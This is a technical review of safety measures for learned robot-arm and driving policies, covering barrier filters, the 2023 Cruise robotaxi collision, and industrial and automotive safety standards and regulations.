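With α = 2 per second and a stationary hand, the gripper may approach at up to 60 centimetres a second when it is 30 centimetres from the margin, and up to 20 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres away. If the policy commands 50 centimetres a second, the filter begins to slow the gripper 25 centimetres from the margin. The permitted speed falls to zero at the margin, so the gripper never crosses it.

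That guarantee depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- If the cameras place the hand 3 centimetres too far away, the gripper can end up 3 centimetres inside the margin.
- If the hand approaches at 10 centimetres a second but the filter treats it as stationary, the hand can get 5 centimetres inside the margin before the gripper retreats equally fast.
- If the distance measurements are more than about 0.18 seconds old, a policy that always approaches at the permitted speed will overshoot the margin. The limit is 1/(*e*α), so a larger α tolerates less delay.
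- If the sensors miss the hand completely, the filter passes the policy's command through unchanged.

Sometimes no command satisfies all of the filter's inequalities, such as when hands approach from both sides or the arm would have to retreat faster than its motors allow. Engineers need a separate fallback for these cases.

### Tests on learned policies

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) filters the commands of the VLA π0.5 to keep the whole arm and any object in its gripper from hitting obstacles. It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation on the map to get a function *h* that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. The filter applies the inequality at points spread over the arm and the held object.

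The filter was tested on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with added obstacles, in 1,600 simulated episodes per method. VLSA, an earlier filter, fits an ellipsoid around the obstacle most likely to cause a collision and protects only the gripper.

| Method | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Completed it without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
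| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but also completed fewer tasks, so the share of tasks completed safely was about the same. Its effect on task success varied. On long tasks, success rose from 39.5 per cent with the policy alone to 53.0 per cent, because the filter prevented collisions that would have ended the episode. On tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Some arms kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked them from touching.

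Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper and errors in how the simulator handles contact. They excluded contacts that the simulator recorded when the visible shapes did not overlap, which removed 59 per cent of VLPSA's collisions but only 11 per cent of the unfiltered policy's. They report that the statistically clear differences remained under the benchmark's original rule.

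The filter also ran on a real Franka FR3 arm. The policy produced a new action chunk 10 times a second, the map updated 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second, so the arm could avoid an obstacle without waiting for the policy. Computing speed was a major constraint. In a timing test, updating a map of the whole workspace at one-centimetre resolution took 262 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second would travel 13 centimetres. Using that resolution only near the task and three centimetres elsewhere cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds. In one continuous trial, the arm placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and *h* stayed positive throughout. The trial shows that the method can work on hardware, but one trial is too few to estimate a collision rate.

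Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a simpler filter with less demanding perception. It represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the hazard as a sixth. A camera tracks the hazard's centre every quarter of a second, and the filter assumes that the hazard's shape and orientation stay the same. Across six simulated conditions, one with a stationary hazard and five with a moving one, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

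Agarwal states that the mathematical guarantee does not cover the deployed system. The proof assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous control, but in practice the hazard moves between updates, and the robot relies on camera estimates and acts in separate control steps. If no command satisfies the filter's inequalities, the system executes the policy's original action, which keeps the task moving but removes the filter's protection.

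Filters can also make a learned policy perform worse by pushing the arm into states that its training did not cover. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) avoided this by braking the arm along the path the policy had already planned. Before the arm moves, reachability analysis checks that it can brake safely despite uncertainty about how people will move. They tested the approach on three real tasks with people nearby, and report up to 68 per cent better task success than with reactive methods such as barrier filters. That figure is from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The arm also can't go around an obstacle that stays in its way, because it can only brake along the planned path.

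For driving, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers how to pair a high-performance controller, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, with a conventional fallback. Gao and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, the speed limit on their learned planner described in the first section, which prevented most at-fault front collisions in their tests. Like a barrier filter, the limit overrides the planner only when necessary, but it has no comparable proof of safety.

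### Retrying, recovering and calling a person

After a safe stop, the robot can try the task again. If a policy succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts and its failures are independent, allowing a second attempt raises the success rate to 91 per cent. But failures are often not independent. Suppose the policy always fails in a fifth of scenes and succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time in the rest. Its overall success rate is still 70 per cent, but a second attempt raises it to only 79 per cent, and further attempts cannot raise it above 80 per cent. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for instance by knocking the cup over.

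Changing an action before the robot executes it avoids some of these problems, but Park and colleagues raised simulated success by only four percentage points when they picked the action chunk with the lowest failure score. Learned recovery can help more if training covers the right situations. The *RL-100* policies, for example, recovered when people pulled at the objects. Neither experiment measured how often a robot recovers after a monitor raises an alarm and stops it, and such measurements seem to be rare.

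Handing control to a person takes longer. A remote operator might need five seconds just to connect, and a car at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres in that time, so the car has to reach a stable state by itself first. An arm on a table can usually hold still and wait, provided nobody is trapped and the load is secure. The person then needs to know what the robot detected and what it has done since, which a video clip of the alarm may not show.

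### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the report and the analysis. He cautions that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that both documents probably present Cruise in the best possible light.

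The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane against a signal as the car approached. The car meanwhile accelerated from about 2.5 to 6 metres a second, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths on which the Nissan and the pedestrian could collide, but it did not consider a collision between them.

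She entered the lane 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 8.2 metres a second. At the braking rate assumed earlier, 6 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 5.6 metres to stop, leaving about 0.11 seconds to detect her and decide to brake. Its software sent the first braking command after 0.53 seconds, and the car hit her 0.25 seconds later. Exponent concluded that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact.

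The car's next action depended on how its software classified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem chose whether to pull over or stay put based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The car's body had largely hidden the pedestrian from its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so the tracked position was wrong. The subsystem classified the frontal collision as a side impact. Exponent's analysis, as quoted in notes by Luu, identifies this misclassification as the root cause of the second movement, because it led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

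| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins against her body |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | The car enters a degraded mode because of the wheel slip |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

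Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, but the car had already stopped, and moving again made the injuries worse. Remote staff could not have prevented this, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Fortune (2024) reconstructed the incident and found that the car had begun to pull over before the first three-second video appeared on the staff's screens.

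A second wrong diagnosis limited the harm. One wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, so the wheels were turning at different speeds. According to Luu's notes, the car's software mistook this for a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car early. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a system that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing. Koopman identifies only the prediction of the pedestrian's movement as machine-learned, and Cruise did not state in its recall report whether the collision detection subsystem was learned. The collision is therefore good evidence about how a robot chooses a response when it has misjudged the situation, but weak evidence about whether a learned classifier is more likely to make that mistake.

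Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should establish where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves again. A brief wait for remote help would be justified even if the car blocked traffic. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged a design that moved the car instead of waiting. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 16 million to 160 million kilometres, and recalled the software in all 950 affected vehicles. It said that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was.

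## Safety requirements for arms and what they mean for learned policies

Installing an arm beside workers requires different evidence from the simulated collision rates in the previous section. Standards for industrial arms begin with a list of safety functions, such as stopping when somebody comes too close. A safety function is one whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury, and the standards limit how often each may fail dangerously per hour of operation. A learned policy can work under these standards today mainly because it doesn't have to perform any of the safety functions itself.

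### What ISO 10218 requires

The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1, *Robotics* (2025), covers the arm and its controller as the manufacturer sells them. Part 2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished application, including the gripper, the objects it handles, the task program and the safeguards. The integrator, the company that assembles the application, must assess the risks of the entire application. Both parts assume a workplace with working adults. Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so an arm that serves tea in a home needs other standards.

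The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, who chaired the working group and is employed by the arm manufacturer Universal Robots. Part 2 also gives each function a default performance level (PL), a grade for reliability that runs from a, the lowest, to e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists these examples:

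| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below 250 millimetres a second | PL d |

A designer can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop probably has a lower level than the protective stop because it is a backup that somebody presses when other safeguards are not enough, while a protective stop may have to work every time a person walks up to the arm.

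The new edition also divides arms into two classes. A Class I arm has moving parts that weigh 10 kilograms or less, can't move its tool faster than 250 millimetres a second and can't press with more than 50 newtons. All other arms are Class II. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) trace the force limit to a study of pain at the University of Mainz. Over the test's contact area of half a square centimetre, 50 newtons gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the pain threshold of every body part in that study.

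An arm's class depends on its maximum capability without any software limits, so a policy that always moves a fast arm slowly doesn't make it a Class I arm. The safety functions of a Class I arm need only performance level (PL) b, while those of a Class II arm generally need PL d.

### What a performance level measures

The ISO 13849-1 standard defines each lettered level by its rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would leave the safety function unable to act when needed.

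| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as PL d.

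A stop circuit with a single channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average has a failure rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL b. If a second, independent channel is added but nothing tests the channels, the first failure can go unnoticed for years until the other channel fails too. The average rate over a 20-year service life therefore falls only to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c.

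Adding automatic tests that detect 90 per cent of dangerous failures and stop the arm until somebody repairs it lowers the rate to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or PL d. The percentage of dangerous failures detected is called the diagnostic coverage. This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but a voltage surge could destroy both at once. The standard therefore also requires measures against common causes of failure.

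Ferraro and colleagues, who worked from the final drafts, describe two ways for a Class II arm to qualify. The manufacturer can reach PL d with a Category 3 design, in which no single fault disables the safety function. Or it can show a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about one failure in 258 years. The second option permits a single channel with automatic tests.

A safety function is also limited by its weakest part. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a stop that depends on an arm rated PL b and a gripper rated PL c. If the integrator doesn't know the exact failure rates, the combination is rated PL b at most. A learned policy in a safety function would limit the rating in the same way, and there is no accepted method for assigning it a PL.

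### Rules for working beside people

ISO published separate rules for people and arms that share a workspace in 2016, as ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of them into Part 2 of ISO 10218 in 2025. Both parts of the new edition avoid the term "collaborative robot" because, as ISO explains, only an application can be validated as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless holding a sponge but dangerous holding a blade.

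The standard describes three techniques. With hand-guided control, the operator leads the arm by hand. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows down or stops before a person can reach it. With power and force limiting, contact is allowed but must stay below limits on force and pressure. The limits differ for clamping, where the person can't get away, and for a brief knock that pushes the body aside.

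ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit *F* into a speed limit with a simple spring model:

$$v_{max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here *k* is the stiffness of the body part, *m*<sub>H</sub> is its mass and *m*<sub>R</sub> is the effective mass of the moving arm. For a brief knock to the chest, the 2016 document gives a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. With these values, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could move at up to 0.63 metres a second. A rated speed monitor can enforce that limit whatever the policy commands.

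### How far a person walks before the arm stops

If the arm has to stop before any contact, the integrator needs to know how much ground a person can cover in the meantime. ISO 13855, the general standard for positioning protective devices, puts the minimum distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard at

$$S = KT + C$$

*K* is the person's speed, 1.6 metres a second for walking. *T* is the time from when the person enters the zone until the arm stops. *C* allows for the person leaning or reaching in before the device responds. For a flat laser field 0.3 metres above the floor, the 2010 edition sets *C* at 1.08 metres. The 2024 edition splits this allowance into more terms but keeps the product *KT*.

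The table compares a laser scanner with a learned policy whose worst-case reaction time is the 0.6 seconds calculated earlier. The scanner's reaction time of 0.1 seconds is illustrative and includes its stop circuit. In both cases, the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop.

| What triggers the stop | Time to respond | Person walks | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and stop circuit | 0.1 s | 0.48 m | 1.56 m |
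| Learned policy | 0.6 s | 1.28 m | 2.36 m |

The policy's delay alone accounts for 0.96 metres. If the arm is moving towards the person at 0.5 metres a second, it covers another 0.3 metres during that delay, which speed and separation monitoring also has to include.

Some factories could spare the extra floor space. The bigger problem is that the formula needs a *T* that the system never exceeds. If the policy doesn't react to the person at all, no distance is large enough. The 0.6-second figure assumes that the network always finishes within 0.1 seconds and that the policy then does the right thing. The *LIBERO-MAX* trials give little reason to count on the second assumption when something changes partway through a task.

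A safety scanner triggers on any sufficiently large object inside its field, which is much easier than recognising a person. It tests itself continuously, its manufacturer guarantees a maximum response time, and scanners rated PL d are common. The stop signal goes through a separate rated circuit to the arm's safety controller, so the arm stops even if the policy's computer has crashed.

### A policy that only requests motion

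In this arrangement, the policy sends joint targets as usual, while the safety controller compares the measured positions and speeds with fixed limits. If the policy commands a motion that breaks a limit, the safety controller stops the arm. Policy errors, however frequent, do not lower the performance level of the stop.

This also lets engineers replace the network with a retrained one without validating the stop circuit again, provided the risk assessment still describes what the arm does. A new policy that picks up knives as well as cups would need a new assessment even if no limit changed.

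Even when a separate safety function enforces the limits, a policy that often exceeds them causes frequent stops, and staff may be tempted to widen the limits or bypass the scanner. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI outside the function that can still affect it, for example by triggering it more often. A third group, AI with no effect on safety, includes only systems separated well enough from the safety function to rule out such effects. Most learned policies for arms with a safety-rated stop probably belong in the second group.

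### A policy that performs the safety function

Safety requirements are far harder to meet when the policy itself is responsible for stopping the arm for people. Suppose people approach an arm ten times an hour and the policy misses one approach in 10,000. That makes one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours, a rate a thousand times the upper limit for PL d. To stay within the limit, the policy could miss no more than one approach in ten million. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the rates in ISO 13849-1 mainly describe hardware failures.

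Testing alone can't easily close this gap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the policy would have to run for about 3 million hours without one. A hundred arms working day and night would need almost three and a half years. Strictly, the count would start again after every retraining.

The usual methods for raising a performance level also work poorly on a network's decisions:

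- Two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image. Networks with different designs may still share mistakes if they learned from similar data, so the benefit of a second channel is hard to calculate.
- Automatic tests can find a damaged memory chip, but they can't tell that an undamaged network has misread an image. Runtime monitors try to, but ISO 13849-1 would class even ReAP's detection rate of about 80 per cent as low diagnostic coverage.
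- Safety software normally follows from written requirements, which developers trace through the design and code to the tests. No particular group of weights in a VLA corresponds to the requirement "stop for people".

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no method for verifying a trained network. Its software tables mark artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above, but only when a system uses it to correct faults. People sometimes misread this entry as a general ban on machine learning. Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause or annex on machine learning.

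ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more flexible and classifies AI technologies by how well existing safety methods fit them. Existing methods are adequate for some simple models. Other models need extra methods to cover the gaps, and for the rest no adequate set of methods is known. A VLA with billions of parameters probably falls in the last group. A small network that only detects people is a better candidate for these methods, since engineers can at least define a correct answer for each image and count the errors.

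The report is only guidance, so a manufacturer can't claim conformity with it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still in draft in 2025. The series is meant to turn the guidance into requirements, with separate parts for explanation and examples. Even with a finished version, manufacturers would still have to produce the evidence themselves, which is the main difficulty.

### The European Machinery Regulation

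Standards are voluntary in principle, but European law makes some of the same demands binding. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out the conformity assessment itself. But if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" ensures a safety function, an independent body must be involved in assessing that system.

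A learned policy that only requests motion doesn't make an arm subject to the outside assessment, but a learned camera system that triggers the protective stop may, because it performs the safety function. The second case is uncertain because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". In ordinary language the term suggests a system that keeps learning after sale, but Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a network with fixed weights can also qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek has an interest in the broader reading because it sells testing services, but a cautious manufacturer would still plan for it.

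Several duties apply to the control system as a whole:

- Faults in the hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could be hazardous.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Such a machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must be able to correct the machine at all times.

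The data from the last point must remain available for a year. Rated position limits can keep the arm within its movement space. The defined task is harder to enforce for a VLA, which accepts almost any written instruction, so a manufacturer may have to restrict the instructions or the objects within reach.

Retraining can also have legal consequences. Under European Union rules, a software change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and the machine then needs certain additional protective measures. Anyone who makes such a modification professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

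A separate law, the AI Act, would have imposed a second set of technical requirements on many of the same systems. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that the two sets could have overlapped. The amendment moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission still has to write the details.

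| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 7 September 2026 | The EU lists both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the old Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| March 2027 | Deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards in Europe |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the detailed AI requirements for machinery to apply |

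A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. The September listing refers to the Directive, so manufacturers will probably need a new listing to get the same presumption under the Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standard on AI exists under the Regulation yet. Until one does, manufacturers may use suitable standards written for the AI Act.

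### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218-1 does not cover the hazards of moving an arm around on a mobile base. This leaves a gap for humanoids and other balancing robots, which would fall over if a stop cut their power.

In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels, and it was still an early working draft that year. ISO projects commonly take about three years, which would put publication in 2028, so manufacturers selling such robots in late 2026 most likely do so without it.

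The Machinery Regulation applies to these robots anyway. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, and it requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional risks. It also allows the stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel or sit down before it cuts the power. But the controller that lowers the robot must keep working during the emergency, and if that controller is a neural network, the network is arguably performing a safety function. It may then be impossible to keep the learned part outside the safety functions, an approach that works well for an arm on a table.

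### Harm within the permitted limits

Limits on speed, force and position prevent injuries from the arm's motion, but do much less to prevent injuries from what the arm is holding. For example, an arm carrying hot tea at 250 millimetres a second, the permitted reduced speed, could tip the cup over somebody's hand without breaking any speed or force limit, so the safety controller would not stop it.

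A protective stop can itself spill the tea. If the arm stops from 0.25 metres per second in 0.05 seconds, it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, the tea in a cup 8 centimetres wide then rises about 2 centimetres at the front edge. A gentler stop would keep the tea in the cup but take longer, which increases the required separation distance.

Sharp objects cause a similar problem. The force test for a Class I arm assumes a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres. If the gripper holds a blade that touches the skin over 0.01 square centimetres, the same 50 newtons produces fifty times the pressure. The arm would still be Class I, because the classification doesn't cover the gripper or whatever it holds.

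The limits also don't stop a policy from putting a solvent bottle on a hot plate or handing somebody the wrong medicine, because each movement could be slow, gentle and inside the permitted space. Detecting the error requires identifying the objects, which a safety controller that only measures joints and distances can't do.

The integrator still has to deal with such hazards. ISO uses a hot metal bolt as an example of a small but harmful load, and the Machinery Regulation requires that no piece held by the machine falls or is ejected. Ordinary engineering can address some of these hazards. A lid and cooler tea reduce the risk of scalding, and a rated load-holding function could keep the gripper closed except over the table. These measures work whatever the policy does, but each covers only a hazard that somebody anticipated. Anticipating hazards is harder when people bought the policy because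 it can handle new objects and instructions.

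## Safety requirements for vehicles and what they mean for learned policies

A safety scanner can stop a robot arm without identifying what has entered its field. A car in traffic has to judge which objects matter, because it constantly passes close to people, parked cars and oncoming lorries, and it would never move if it stopped for all of them. In a car with a learned planner, a neural network makes many of these judgements. One standard covers broken parts, and a separate one covers wrong judgements.

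### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The sum gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for a sum of 7 to D for a sum of 10. Hazards in a driverless car tend to get high ratings because nobody inside can correct a mistake. For an ASIL D hazard, the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous driving.

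ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although every part works as designed. ISO (2022) calls the cause a functional insufficiency, which means that either the specification or the performance was inadequate. A triggering condition, such as low sun, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. These four cases show where the line runs:

| Case | What happens | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dead camera | The electronics stop delivering images | ISO 26262 |
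| Sun-blinded camera | An intact camera can't show a pedestrian against low sun | ISO 21448 |
| Misjudged pedestrian | An intact network predicts that she will wait at the kerb | ISO 21448 |
| Late plan | The car brakes too late | Depends on the cause |

ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* states that ISO 21448 does not cover sensor damage. The software vendor itemis gives a camera in low sun as the classic example of a problem the standard covers.

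Suppose the planner has to deliver a new plan every 100 milliseconds. If a software bug delays one plan to 400 milliseconds, that is a malfunction under ISO 26262, and a simple timer can detect it. If every plan arrives on time but the network needs four images to recognise a pedestrian, the car brakes just as late and the timer detects nothing. That delay is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also covers a specification that allows 100 milliseconds when the situation requires 50.

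Much of a learned planner's risk therefore falls under ISO 21448. As with robot arms, an undamaged network can make a wrong decision. ISO acknowledges that this kind of insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but treats it separately because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 still applies to the computer that runs the network, the brakes and any backup system.

ISO 21448 requires engineers to find hazardous scenarios, reduce their risk and estimate how many remain undiscovered. One of its examples combines two insufficiencies in a driver-assistance system. The car follows a wrong trajectory under one triggering condition, and the camera that watches the driver misses inattention under another. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. That combination is unlikely if the conditions are independent, but low sun could blind the road-facing and driver-facing cameras at once.

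Manufacturers choose and justify their own acceptable level of risk, such as one accident per so many kilometres. Demonstrating a very low accident rate by testing alone is as impractical for cars as it is for robot arms. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 440 million kilometres without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Manufacturers therefore also rely on simulation and scenario tests.

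### Evidence for the learned parts

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine-learned components. It asks for a chain of evidence from the behaviour of the vehicle down to the training data. For a pedestrian detector, the chain might run like this:

1. The car must stop for pedestrians at dusk. Engineers translate this into a requirement for the network, such as a minimum detection rate at 40 metres within 0.3 seconds.
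2. They specify what the data must contain, including dark clothing and people half hidden by parked cars, and check the labels and the gaps.
3. They test the network on separate data, analyse why it fails and add measures outside it, such as a second kind of sensor.
4. After release, they monitor the fleet for conditions that the data missed, and repeat the work when they retrain.

The manufacturer then explains in an assurance argument why this evidence is sufficient. The document does not set a permitted error rate for every network, so two manufacturers can follow it and accept different risks.

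UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence, and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and weaknesses that the argument must address, including those of machine learning, but does not prescribe a particular design or road test.

Its approach to monitoring is useful for learned planners. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that ties it to a claim in the safety case. For example, the claim might be that the car reacts late to a cut-in, after more than 0.5 seconds, at most once in 10,000 kilometres. If the fleet records five late reactions in that distance, the claim is in doubt even if nobody crashed.

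Choosing a good indicator is hard. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested candidates on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an ROC-AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with 0.83. Both are much better than chance, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false.

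### Where the car stops

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it has to stop in a minimal risk condition. The newer UN rules use the term *mitigated* risk condition, which is more accurate because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger. In ISO 21448, a "fallback" is a response that either brings the vehicle to this condition or keeps it driving by other means. A fallback can follow a component failure, a detected insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. If a car misjudges a pedestrian and doesn't detect the mistake, nothing triggers a fallback.

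UN Regulation 157 sets precise requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It has applied since 2021 and has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour since 2023. The system must check itself continuously for failures and prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. If the driver does not respond, the system may start a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared with the hazard lights on. If there is a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

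The car covers 361 metres during those 10 seconds at a constant 130 kilometres an hour, and another 163 metres while it brakes. This kind of handover suits a planned exit or a slowly degrading sensor, but it is too slow for a pedestrian 20 metres away.

For sudden events, Regulation 157 sets a response time. The car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision exceeds

$$TTC = \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

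where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time equivalent of braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the rest leaves 0.35 seconds to react. With a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A planner that took 0.6 seconds to react, the worst case calculated earlier for an arm policy, would hit the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 5.5 metres a second.

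Timing starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that, so the slow planner can still pass if it recognises the cut-in early. The rule applies to the whole response, whether the planner is a formula or a network.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for rules on systems that do all the driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a security vendor, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. If there is no such person, or the person does not respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management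 system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The car must drive at least as safely as a competent human.

These rules contain fewer fixed limits than Regulation 157. According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a learned planner, which might pass a short list of known tests and fail in other situations. It also makes the result of an assessment depend heavily on how well an authority can examine the manufacturer's argument.

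The same text exists in two legal forms. One of them, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It is still a draft as of October 2026. The UN notified the parties on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it should enter into force around 30 January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the agreement has 62 parties, and more than half took part in a unanimous vote. At least 13 would have to object to block adoption, which seems unlikely.

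The June vote established Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. The regulation binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. China has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE pointed out that this requirement does not cover cases where the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or where conflicts arise on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A car that stopped on a railway crossing would count as a success under this item. The working group has postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision.

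The car must also store data about safety-related events. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a late change to the global regulation requires this data to include images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In the Cruise collision, a recording that ended 7 seconds after the impact would have missed the last 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop.

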